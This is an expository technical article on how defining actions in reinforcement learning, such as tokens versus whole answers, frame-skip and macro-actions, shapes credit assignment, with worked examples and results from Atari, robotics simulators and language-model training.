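# Choice of action space in reinforcement learning and its effect on credit assignment

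## What counts as an action, and how reward reaches it

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards that measure how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. Before training starts, a designer has to define the *action space*, the set of actions the program can choose from at each decision. A robot arm can learn to set the voltage on each motor, or it can learn to pick a position for its hand and leave the voltages to an ordinary control program. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the designer can treat either each token or the whole answer as one action. This choice affects *credit assignment*, which is how a training method traces reward back to the behaviour that earned it. Credit assignment in turn affects how quickly and stably the program learns, and sometimes what it learns.

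Designers have no general theory for choosing which actions to use. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call such choices "more art than science". Their examples of actions range from motor voltages to a person's decision to go to graduate school. In an exercise on driving, they ask whether the actions should be defined at the pedals and steering wheel, as the torque of the tyres on the road, as the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or as the choice of destination. Their working rule is that whatever the learner cannot change at will belongs to its environment. So if a program chooses the target temperature of a chemical vat and a conventional regulator controls the heating elements, the regulator is part of the environment that the program must learn to deal with.

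### From reward to an update

The usual formal setting is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. The *return* from some moment onward is the sum of the rewards that follow,

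G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number up to 1, shrinks a reward once for every decision that lies in between. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The *horizon* is the number of decisions over which credit must spread.

Text generation can be described in the same way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token, which is appended to form the next state. The complete answer usually receives a single score at the end. The paper sets γ to 1 because every answer ends.

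Most methods work with average returns. V(s) is the policy's average return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A learned estimate of either one is called a *critic*. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better action a does than the policy's average from the same state.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest *policy gradient* method. It runs the policy for an episode, records the total reward R, and moves the parameters along

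∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where J is the expected reward, E is an average over episodes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Every action in a well-rewarded episode becomes more likely, in proportion to R. The environment's own probabilities drop out of the formula because they do not depend on the parameters. An action cannot influence rewards that came before it, so one may leave those out of its weight. One may also subtract a *baseline*, such as V(s), that does not depend on the action. As Shen and colleagues show, such changes leave the average update as it was, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero. Their use is to cut noise. With V(s) as baseline, each action's weight becomes an estimate of its advantage.

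Full returns are noisy, and a method that depends on them has to wait for the end of the episode. *Temporal-difference learning* instead trains the critic toward the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate at the next state. The remaining gap,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

also serves as an estimate of the advantage. If the critic is exact, the average of δₜ equals the advantage. If the critic is wrong, δₜ inherits its errors, so the designer exchanges noise for bias.

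Fresh data cost time, so many methods use one batch for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the one that produced the batch. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles the drift with the *importance ratio* ρ, the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each action PPO maximises

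min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function cuts ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth, and an action with a negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. *Clipping* of this kind keeps a batch of old data from pulling the policy too far.

### Actions that take time

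An action can last more than one step. A *macro-action* is a sequence of basic actions treated as one action. *Open-loop execution* means carrying out such a sequence without looking at the states along the way. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) generalised macro-actions to *options*. An option has its own policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A basic action is an option that lasts one step. The paper's example of a longer option is opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. The policy can respond to the state at every step, so it can recover if the hand slips, unlike a macro-action executed open-loop.

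If a top-level policy chooses only among options and runs each to its end, the result is a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues prove this, and the proof lets them carry ordinary learning rules over almost unchanged. Suppose an option led from state s to state s′ in k steps and collected discounted reward r on the way. The critic's estimate for that option then moves toward

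r + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′)

with the maximum over the options available in s′. The exponent k ties the discount to the steps that passed, whatever the number of decisions.

One test of options used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The basic actions were moves up, down, left and right, each of which failed a third of the time. There were also eight ready-made options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. In a planning test with the goal in a hallway, two rounds of computation with basic actions gave correct values only to cells within two steps of the goal. Two rounds with hallway options gave accurate values to every cell and produced a complete optimal policy. In a learning test, programs with hallway options reached the goal much sooner than those with only basic actions, even in the first episode.

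The benefit depended on where the options ended. When the goal lay in the middle of a room, a program with only hallway options could reach it only by chance while moving between hallways, and it eventually did worse than programs that had the basic moves, with or without the options. Adding options to the basic actions can also slow planning. Sutton and colleagues cite research in which this happened when there were too many macro-actions, and other work in which it happened when the initial value estimates were too optimistic.

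### What credit is

Marvin Minsky posed the problem of credit in 1961, asking how a learner should divide credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) found that researchers share this intuition but differ on which quantity to compute. They propose a common form, in which an *assignment* is a function K(c, a, g) that takes a context c (usually the state), an action a and a goal g, and returns the action's influence on the goal. The *credit assignment problem* is then to use experience to find parameters for an approximate function that matches K for every context, action and goal.

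The advantage is one such K. Others evaluate an action once the outcome is known, or compare what happened with what might have happened otherwise. According to the survey, a causal measure of influence is reliable but very hard to learn from data, while Q-values are easier to learn but reflect only statistical association. The second argument of K ranges over the action set, so a designer who redefines the actions also redefines the function that the critic has to learn.

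The survey gives the example of a task in which the first action alone determines the outcome. After a correct first action, every later action is optimal, but none deserves credit because any alternative would have done as well. An action's presence in a successful episode is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to the success.

In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue that the difficulty of credit assignment depends on how much information the untrained policy's actions carry about the return, averaged over the states it visits. If that quantity is close to zero, the learner has almost nothing to learn from. They argue that rare rewards are not the cause, because adding a constant to every reward provides feedback at every step without making the task easier. They mention options as one remedy,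 since well-chosen options shorten the horizon.

### The unit of choice and the unit of credit

The formulas above use "action" both for what the policy picks and for what the update rewards, but the two can differ. The *unit of choice* is what the policy samples at one decision, such as a torque, a token or a chunk of motor commands. The *unit of credit* is the stretch of behaviour that gets a single advantage, value estimate or importance ratio in the update, and it can be longer than the unit of choice.

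Work on language models often distinguishes two levels of action. In token-level reinforcement learning, one step of the decision process is one token, while in sequence-level reinforcement learning, one step is a complete response or a *turn*, meaning one model output in a longer exchange with an environment (*SeeUPO*, 2026). *GPG* (2025) covers both levels by dividing an output into K macro-actions. Setting K to the number of tokens gives the standard token-level policy gradient, and setting K to 1 makes the whole response a single action. The model samples token by token in all these cases, so K changes only the unit of credit. A method can also mix units within one update. GRPO, a common training method for language models, gives a whole response one advantage but each token its own importance ratio, while *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) computes the ratio over the whole response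 as well.

### Three tokens, eight answers

A small example shows the effect of the unit of credit. An answer consists of three tokens, each 0 or 1. The answer 111 earns a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0. The untrained policy picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each token, so each answer has probability 1/8. There is no discounting.

Suppose first that the answer is one choice among eight. When the policy happens to produce 111, REINFORCE moves the parameters along ∇ log π(111). Now suppose that the answer is three choices between two. REINFORCE adds up three gradients, one per token. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

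log π(111) = log π(1) + log π(1 | 1) + log π(1 | 11)

The two updates are therefore identical in every sample, not just on average, so it makes no difference in plain REINFORCE whether the answer counts as one action or three.

The equality assumes the same policy network on both sides. A table with eight scores, one per answer, would be a different policy, because raising the score of 111 would not change how likely 110 is relative to 000. In the token-by-token policy, raising the probabilities along the path to 111 also makes 110 more likely relative to 000, because 110 shares its first two steps with 111.

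A perfect critic gives the exact expected reward at every step. This is 1/8 before the first token, 1/4 after one correct token, 1/2 after two, and 1 after three. After any wrong token it is 0. Each token's advantage is the change in expected reward it causes. Answer-level credit instead assigns all three tokens the final reward minus 1/8.

| Answer | Advantages from a perfect token critic | Answer-level advantage, the same for each token |
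|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 7/8 |
| 110 | 1/8, 1/4, −1/2 | −1/8 |
| 100 or 101 | 1/8, −1/4, 0 | −1/8 |
| any answer that starts with 0 | −1/8, 0, 0 | −1/8 |

On the rewarded path, the token critic gives most of the credit to the last token, which raises the chance of reward from 1/2 to 1. If the first token is wrong, the critic gives it −1/8 and gives the later tokens zero, because they can no longer change the outcome. The answer-level rule gives all three tokens −1/8. In the answer 110, the token critic gives the two correct tokens positive credit, while the answer-level rule penalises them for the third token's mistake.

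The token advantages in each row add up to the answer-level figure. On the rewarded path, 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8. Pan and Schölkopf (2024) prove in *Skill or Luck?* that in any environment without randomness, the advantages along a path, discounted if the return is discounted, sum to the return minus the value of the starting state. If the environment has randomness of its own, the sum needs an extra term for the part of the return that the agent did not cause, which they call luck. Plain text generation has no such term, because appending a chosen token involves no randomness.

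Both rules also produce the same update on average, but answer-level credit is noisier. If one adjustable score sets the odds that the first token is a 1, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that score is 1/2 for a 1 and −1/2 for a 0. With the perfect token critic, a correct token contributes 1/8 × 1/2 and a wrong one −1/8 × −1/2, so every sample gives exactly 1/16. With answer-level credit, the samples give 7/16, 1/16 or −1/16. Their mean is also 1/16, but their standard deviation is about two and a half times the mean.

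This comparison favors the token critic because it assumes the critic makes no errors. If the critic estimated the value after a correct first token as 1/16 instead of the true 1/4, the temporal-difference estimate for that token would be −1/16, and training would discourage the right choice. The critic must also estimate values for seven different beginnings, including the empty one. The answer-level rule needs only the average reward for the prompt, which can be estimated by sampling several answers.

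Arumugam and colleagues propose a measure that describes the same situation in bits. Under the uniform policy, the complete answer carries 0.54 bits of information about the reward. The three tokens, weighted by how often the policy reaches a state where they still matter, carry 0.14, 0.16 and 0.25 bits, which sum to 0.54 before rounding. Splitting the answer into tokens therefore divides the same total information among three decisions, so each carries less than the complete answer.

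### Five places where the choice enters

Exploration is one part of a training method that depends on how an action is defined. The definition makes no difference in the example, where a uniform policy over tokens is also a uniform policy over answers, so both versions find the reward by luck equally often. But when a program moves through space, random behaviour covers more ground if each action lasts longer. A program that steps left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up about 10 cells from where it began, or about 20 if it holds each choice for four steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, conclude that exploration needs rescaling whenever the duration of an action changes, and for continuous actions they use noise that stays correlated over physical time.

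The shorter an action, the less it affects the return, and the harder it is for a critic to tell good actions from bad. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for a controller that acts every δt seconds, Q(s, a) differs from V(s) only by an amount proportional to δt. Once the critic's errors exceed that difference, it is likely to rank actions incorrectly. In the limit of continuous time, Q does not depend on the action. Methods that work without Q have a related problem. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) shows that the variance of the policy gradient grows like 1/δt in environments with randomness.

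PPO's importance ratio and clipping depend on the unit of credit, so token-level and answer-level updates can differ in PPO even though they are equal in REINFORCE. Suppose earlier updates have raised the probability of each token on the path to 111 from 0.5 to 0.55. Each token's ratio is 1.1, which is inside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1³ = 1.331, which is outside it. PPO therefore keeps raising the answer's probability if it clips each token's ratio, but stops if it clips the ratio for the whole answer.

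The gap grows quickly with the length of the response. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a response-level ratio of about 21,000. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, observe that response-level ratios can span several orders of magnitude in long agentic runs, so a few samples dominate the average. They also show that, even before any clipping, the two kinds of ratio estimate gradients of different objectives. The response-level ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. Token-level ratios correct for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which is still distributed as under the old policy, so they estimate the gradient of a substitute objective. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes that substitute as a first-order approximation that is good while the two policies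 are close. In the example, it replaces 1.331 with 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.3.

Discounting applies once per decision, so its effect also depends on what counts as an action. As a rule of thumb, a learner with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead, or 100 for γ = 0.99. At that γ, a controller that acts 10 times a second looks about 10 seconds ahead, while one that acts 50 times a second looks only about 2 seconds ahead. To look 10 seconds ahead, the faster controller needs a γ of about 0.998, the fifth root of 0.99. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which removes this effect, though Shen and colleagues note that some implementations keep a factor slightly below 1 when they estimate advantages.

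The last of the five is the weight of each action in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss has one term per action, and the reward does not determine how to combine the terms, so someone must choose. The choice makes no difference in the example because all answers have three tokens, but it would matter if the policy could also stop after one token. Averaging within each answer first would then give each token of a three-token answer a third of the weight of the token in a one-token answer. Averaging over all tokens in the batch would weight tokens equally, but would give a three-token answer three times the total weight of a one-token answer.

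### Fewer decisions or fewer alternatives

Larger actions mean fewer decisions but more alternatives at each. If a behaviour consists of d decisions with b alternatives each, treating it as one decision requires bᵈ alternatives, which is 2³ = 8 in the example. In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) do the reverse, breaking a choice from a large set into a series of small choices, down to yes-or-no questions. The environment does not advance until the series is complete, intermediate rewards are zero, and the state records the partial decision.

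The conversion is exact if the discount factor for each small choice is γ^(1/d), so that d of them together discount by γ. Majeed and Hutter prove that a policy close enough to optimal in the converted problem is also near-optimal in the original one. The conversion makes the horizon d times as long and adds states for the partial decisions. With eight actions, each original state becomes seven, one for each of the beginnings that the token critic had to value. In return, the conversion gives a better guarantee on how far the states of an arbitrary problem can be compressed. The earlier bound on the number of compressed states was exponential in the number of actions, while the new bound grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number.

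When a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens writes a 100-token answer, the answer can be treated as 100 decisions among 50,000 alternatives each, or as one decision among roughly 10⁴⁷⁰. No network can score that many alternatives separately, so models still choose one token at a time, and researchers who want larger actions mostly assign credit to longer sequences of tokens.

Macro-actions have a further drawback in robotics and games, because the environment can change while a macro-action is being carried out. Suppose a learner takes two steps, with two possible actions at each, and can observe one of two things after the first step. If it commits to both actions in advance, as in open-loop execution, it has four possible plans. If it looks before the second step, it has eight, because it can choose a separate response to each observation. Open-loop execution rules out the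 four plans in which the second action depends on the observation. Sutton and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that the best policy over a restricted set of options may achieve less than the best policy over basic actions, however well the learner learns.

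## How long an action lasts: Atari games and simulated physics

The Atari 2600 games that serve as a standard benchmark run at 60 frames a second. A program can choose a different action on every frame, but few do. With *frame-skip*, the program looks at the screen and picks an action, and the emulator repeats that action for d frames before the program looks again. This is open-loop execution of the simplest kind of macro-action, in which every step is the same. The joystick and button allow 18 basic actions, so repeating one action for four frames leaves 18 alternatives per decision, while choosing all four freely would give 18⁴ = 104,976.

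DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from raw pixels, trains a critic Q(s, a) by temporal-difference learning and picks the action with the highest value. It used d = 4, mainly to save computation. *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015) showed that d also had a large effect on the score in all six games tested. In two of them, a large skip gave the best results published until then. In Seaquest, the best skip was 180 frames, or one decision every three seconds. These experiments used neuroevolution, which selects whole networks by their final scores and assigns no credit to single actions. The 180-frame result therefore shows that long actions can suit a game, but it is not evidence that they make credit assignment easier.

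Frame-skip changes the program's observations as well as its actions, so a comparison between two frame-skips tests the effect of both. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), the current default is to skip four frames, merge the last two into one image, and pass the program a stack of four such images as the state. Changing the skip or the stack changes DQN's scores considerably, which suggests that the games in this form are not strictly Markov decision processes.

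### What repetition costs and what it saves

Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when repetition should pay. They measure its cost by the *price of inertia*,

Δ = max [ Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, aa) ]

with the maximum over all states and actions. Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, and Q\*(s, aa) is the return from taking it twice and acting optimally afterwards. Δ is small if the agent can easily undo one repetition too many, and large if a single extra step can send it over a cliff.

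Holding an action for d steps adds d − 1 repetitions. Each costs at most Δ, and discounting shrinks the later ones, so one decision costs at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻²). The agent may pay this again every d steps. Adding up all the payments gives a bound on how much the best policy with repetition can fall short of the best policy without it:

loss ≤ Δ · (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ))

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 50Δ for d = 2 and 75Δ for d = 4, and never exceeds 100Δ. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues construct problems where the loss equals the bound, though they expect the loss to be smaller on most tasks.

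Repetition reduces the loss caused by the critic's errors. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, a policy that always picks the highest estimate loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 198ε at γ = 0.99. With repetition, γᵈ replaces γ because the agent has fewer chances to choose wrongly, and for d = 4 the bound drops to about 49ε. The total loss is therefore at most 198ε without repetition and 75Δ + 49ε with it. If the critic is equally accurate in both cases, the second bound is lower whenever Δ is below about 2ε. These are worst cases, but they show that repetition suits tasks in which the critic is poor and mistakes can be undone with little loss of return.

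In a grid world with pits, the researchers set Δ directly through the penalty for falling in. With exact values, repeating actions always reduced reward, and the loss grew with d. When they then ran Q-learning with a deliberately coarse critic that gave pairs of neighbouring cells the same values, the best results came with d above 1.

The same happened on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. After 8,000 episodes of temporal-difference learning, d = 3 gave the best results. The researchers also tried shortening the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.99. This cut the average episode by 11.8 steps, to 95.6, but d = 5 with no discounting did better still. Lowering γ changes the agent's objective. Repeating actions restricts which behaviours are available but does not change the value of any of them, provided that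 the agent counts the rewards on skipped frames and discounts by γᵈ per decision.

The largest effect appeared in simulated soccer, with two attackers against two defenders. The learner controlled one defender, which chose among four moves such as marking a player or going to the ball. Its only reward was a 1 at the end, after about 100 decisions, if the attackers had not scored. With d = 1, the defender learned to play only slightly better than at random, but with d = 32 it outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup competition in 2010 and 2012. Some of the gain was present before any learning, since random play kept the attackers from scoring in 10 per cent of episodes with d = 1 and 15 per cent with d = 128. Longer actions helped exploration as well as credit assignment, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

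### Letting the policy choose the duration

The best d differs from task to task, so a designer might let the agent choose a duration along with each action. In the soccer task, an agent that did this by learning a separate value for every pair of action and duration still performed much worse after 50,000 episodes than one with d fixed at 32.

Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, tested the idea on the fighting game Street Fighter II. They trained agents with PPO against one of the game's scripted opponents. The agent with a fixed skip of 4 frames won 74 of 100 test games, the one with 8 won 89, and those with 16 and 60 won all 100, although a skip of 60 allows only one decision a second. An agent that could choose between 4 and 16 frames won 83, and adding 32 frames as an option raised this to 100. The agents that could choose settled on long durations,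 regardless of how near the opponent was or how little health they had left.

These agents had learned to repeat a single attack that the scripted opponent handled badly. Long actions make such a strategy easy to discover, but it seldom worked against other opponents. Against 11 characters absent from training, the 60-frame agent won 10 per cent of its games on average. The 4-frame agent won only 14 per cent, so long actions were not the main reason for the poor transfer. An agent that held each action for a random 4 to 16 frames transferred best, winning 33 per cent, although it had won just 80 games against the opponent it trained on. Nguyen and colleagues ran only 20 games per character, so these averages are rough.

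### Adding macro-actions to the game's own actions

An agent can also keep the basic actions, which repetition replaces, and add longer sequences as extra choices. Hosu, Rebedea and Pascanu (2025), in *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions*, took the 32 most frequent sequences of three to eight actions from recordings of skilled human players and added them to the action set of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. This lowered scores in almost every Atari game.

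Their explanation starts from the trade-off in the previous section between fewer decisions and fewer alternatives. An agent that chooses among f alternatives at each of N decisions has fᴺ possible sequences of choices, so going from 18 alternatives to 50 enlarges the search unless N drops by at least 26 per cent.

However, this count alone cannot explain the lower scores. An agent that chooses at random among the 50 actions picks a macro-action 64 per cent of the time, and each macro-action lasts at least three steps, so the agent's average decision covers at least 2.3 steps. That more than halves the number of decisions, so by the formula the search should have become easier. The second part of the explanation is more convincing. The usual methods treat every macro-action as unrelated to the others, even when two share most of their steps. The critic must then learn 50 values instead of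 18, and experience with one sequence does little to improve the estimate for a similar one.

The remedy, the *macro-action similarity penalty*, adds a term to the critic's loss:

η · ‖ Q(s, ·) − Σ Q(s, ·) ‖²

Here Q(s, ·) lists the values of all actions in state s, η sets the strength of the penalty, and Σ is a matrix with an entry between 0 and 1 for each pair of actions, higher for more similar ones. If Σ pairs each action only with itself, the penalty is zero. If Σ replaces the values q₁ and q₂ of two similar macro-actions with their average, the penalty is η(q₁ − q₂)²/2, which pulls the two values together. When the agent tries one macro-action and the result changes its value, the value of the other moves too, so credit also reaches actions the agent did not take.

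The method learns the table Σ during training by alternating between two phases. It first updates the critic on one batch of experience with the penalty switched on. It then measures the critic's ordinary temporal-difference error on a second batch and adjusts Σ in the direction that would have reduced this error. The extra work adds roughly 20 per cent to the running time.

| Game | Basic actions only | 32 macro-actions | 32 with penalty | 1,024 macro-actions | 1,024 with penalty |
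|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 380 | 253 | 884 | 13 | 380 |
| Frostbite | 4,141 | 3,361 | 5,567 | 470 | 2,477 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,570 | 1,472 | 2,967 | 246 | 933 |
| Seaquest | 19,176 | 13,917 | 23,769 | 4,334 | 9,145 |
| Space Invaders | 12,629 | 7,496 | 16,668 | 1,468 | 6,794 |

Adding 32 macro-actions lowered the score in all five of these games without the penalty and raised it with the penalty. With 1,024 macro-actions (last column), the penalty still helped a great deal, but four of the five games ended well below the score with basic actions alone, and Breakout only matched it. Hosu and colleagues describe the method as robust to the number of macro-actions, but these results support only the weaker claim that the penalty reduces the harm from a large action set.

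In Street Fighter II, where the macro-actions were the game's own attack combinations, the penalty raised the score from about 188,000 with basic actions to 237,000. With a set of more complex combinations, the gain was proportionally smaller, from 537,000 to 594,000. A table Σ learned in one game can be reused in another if the games are similar. The agent scored 815 in Breakout with the table from Space Invaders, but in Space Invaders with the table from Montezuma's Revenge it scored 7,869, far below the 12,629 it reached without macro-actions. The method uses one table for all states, so it cannot treat two sequences as equivalent in an open corridor but very different next to an enemy.

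### Why short steps hide the value of an action

Robot controllers and physics simulators can run at hundreds of steps a second, and a faster controller can react sooner. But Q-learning tends to get worse with shorter steps, even though a controller that decides 100 times a second can in principle always imitate one that decides 10 times a second. This happens because, as the previous section noted, an action's effect on Q shrinks with the time step. Leemon Baird gave this argument in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues later made it precise.

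Suppose that the agent holds action a for a short time δt and follows its policy afterwards. Let r(s, a) be the reward per second, F(s, a) the velocity at which the state moves, and γ the discount factor per second. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δt + γ^δt V(s′)

where s′ is the state after δt seconds. For small δt, the state has moved by about F(s, a) δt, so V(s′) is about V(s) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) δt. The discount γ^δt is about 1 + δt ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in δt² leaves

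Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt · [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ ]

The action appears only inside the bracket, and δt multiplies the whole bracket. Halving the time step therefore halves the difference in value between any two actions, while V(s) stays as large as before.

If a state is worth 10 and the bracketed term is larger by 1 for the best action than for the worst, the Q-values of the two actions differ by 0.05 at 20 decisions a second and by 0.0005 at 2,000. A critic with an error of 0.01, which is 0.1% of the state's value, can tell the actions apart at 20 decisions a second. At 2,000, the error is 20 times the difference between them, so the critic's ranking is close to random.

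The argument holds only if the value function has no jumps. A pendulum too weak to lift itself directly must swing back and forth to gain height. The value changes abruptly at the boundary between states that need one more swing and states that do not, so even a very short action can matter there. The result still holds away from such boundaries. Tallec and colleagues expect the same problem in any task where the return comes from many small actions.

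### Learning the advantage separately

Baird's cure, *advantage updating*, is to learn the bracket itself. Dividing the advantage by the time step gives a rescaled advantage,

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

which does not vanish as δt shrinks. Tallec and colleagues built a version for neural networks, *deep advantage updating*. One network estimates V(s), another estimates A(s, a), and their combination V(s) + δt·A(s, a) takes the place of Q in the temporal-difference update. To keep the two from trading value back and forth, the method subtracts from the second network's output its output for the policy's own action, so that this action always has an advantage of zero.

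The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has to shrink in proportion to δt. A controller with steps a tenth as long collects ten times as many samples per second, so each sample should change the networks' parameters a tenth as much. Tallec and colleagues prove that no other power of δt works. If the learning rate shrinks faster, the networks stop learning as δt approaches zero, and if it shrinks more slowly, their parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

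Exploration also has to change. The common ε-greedy method picks a random action with a small probability ε at every decision. At 1,000 decisions a second with ε = 0.1, a cart gets about 100 random pushes a second, roughly half in each direction, and they cancel. As the time between decisions approaches zero, the randomness in the cart's path disappears. Deep advantage updating instead adds a slowly drifting random number to each action's advantage and picks the action with the highest total, so a random preference lasts long enough to take the agent somewhere new.

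The experiments compared deep advantage updating with DQN and with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions such as torques. They tested 20 to 500 decisions a second on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and 100 to 2,000 on a pendulum and on Cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. Each result averages five runs. As the time between decisions shrank, DDPG's returns fell on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more erratic on the pendulum. Deep advantage updating still performed well on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker, but not clearly on Half-Cheetah.

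The evidence on DQN is weaker because cartpole was the only task with discrete actions, and the results there were too noisy to interpret. The size of the memory of past experience also influenced the results for all methods. It held a million steps at every setting, which is 10,000 seconds of experience at 100 decisions a second but only 500 seconds at 2,000, so agents with short steps trained on a narrower range of recent behaviour.

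Advantage updating needs two functions that must be consistent with each other. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (Zhu, 2026) replaces them with a single new Q-function. For the optimal policy, it equals V(s) + A(s, a)/β in the notation above, where β = −ln γ is the discount rate per second. This expression does not contain the time step, so the differences between the actions' values stay the same size however fast the controller runs. The method estimates the state's velocity from pairs of successive observations and can learn from data that another policy collected. Zhu proves that it converges when the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, under conditions that include a high enough discount rate. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

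A separate problem remains even when the differences between actions are visible, because errors in the critic pass through T/δt successive updates over T seconds, one per decision. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) studies both problems together and looks for conditions under which the reward lost during learning stays small however often the controller acts.

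### Discounting per second or per action

The baselines in these experiments already used a discount factor corrected for the length of the time step. Without that correction, changing the time step would also have changed the objective they were optimizing. A discount factor of 0.99 per action gives a horizon of about 100 actions, which lasts 10 seconds at 10 actions per second but 1 second at 100 actions per second.

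With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, changing how long each action lasts can change which behaviour is best, even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent can collect either a reward of 1 after half a second or a reward of 3 after two seconds. At 10 actions a second, the early reward is worth 0.99⁵ = 0.95 and the late one 3 × 0.99²⁰ = 2.45, so the agent should wait. At 100 actions a second, the early reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 and the late one 3 × 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.40, so it should take the early reward.

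The correction is to fix γ per second and discount by γ^δt for an action lasting δt seconds, so that a discount of 0.99 at 10 actions per second becomes 0.999 at 100. Rewards that accrue over time, such as a bonus for every step that a robot stays upright, must also be multiplied by δt. Otherwise, ten times as many steps give ten times the bonus, and staying upright counts for more relative to the rest of the reward.

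The same question applies to some of the game results. Nguyen and colleagues list one discount factor, 0.94, for all their Street Fighter agents. If it applied once per decision, as is usual with PPO, the 4-frame agent looked about 1 second ahead and the 60-frame agent about 17 seconds. The longer horizon, as well as easier credit assignment, may then have contributed to the perfect record of the agents with long skips.

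In the macro-action experiments, the published pseudocode multiplies the next value by γ once per decision, regardless of how many steps the macro-action lasted. The rule for options in the previous section would multiply it by γᵏ for a macro-action of k steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward 24 steps away keeps 79 per cent of its value if the agent reaches it through single-step actions, but 97 per cent if it uses three macro-actions of eight steps each. The critic therefore assigns higher values to macro-actions just because they last longer.

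### Noise in the policy gradient

Short steps also make policy gradients noisier, as the previous section mentioned. In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, Park, Kim and Kim derive a lower bound on the variance of the REINFORCE gradient:

variance ≥ T c / (δt σ²)

T is the length of an episode in seconds, and σ² is the variance of the noise that the policy adds to its actions. The constant c is the variance in the return that randomness in the environment would still cause if that noise were the same in every episode.

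An episode has T/δt decisions, each with its own independent noise. For a parameter that shifts all actions equally, the gradient estimate is the sum of these noise terms, divided by σ², times the return. The variance of this sum grows with the number of terms, and the random part of the return multiplies it. Shortening the steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 seconds makes the bound 100 times as large, and bringing it back down requires averaging over 100 times as many episodes. Baselines reduce the variance, but they cannot remove the part that comes from events after the action.

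Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had measured the same relation on Acrobot. The variance of the REINFORCE gradient fell as they repeated actions for longer, with a steep drop around d = 3, the skip at which the agent also learned best. They had no explanation at the time, but a plausible one is that repeating actions leaves fewer independent noise terms.

Repeating actions thus reduces the noise, but an agent that has committed to a duration cannot respond to surprises. Park and colleagues give the example of an alarm that goes off at a random moment in a one-second episode. The agent must respond to it within x seconds. If the agent fixes durations in advance, none can be longer than x, so it needs at least 1/x decisions, and the gradient noise grows without limit as x shrinks. An agent that keeps monitoring the state needs two decisions, one at the start and one when the alarm sounds.

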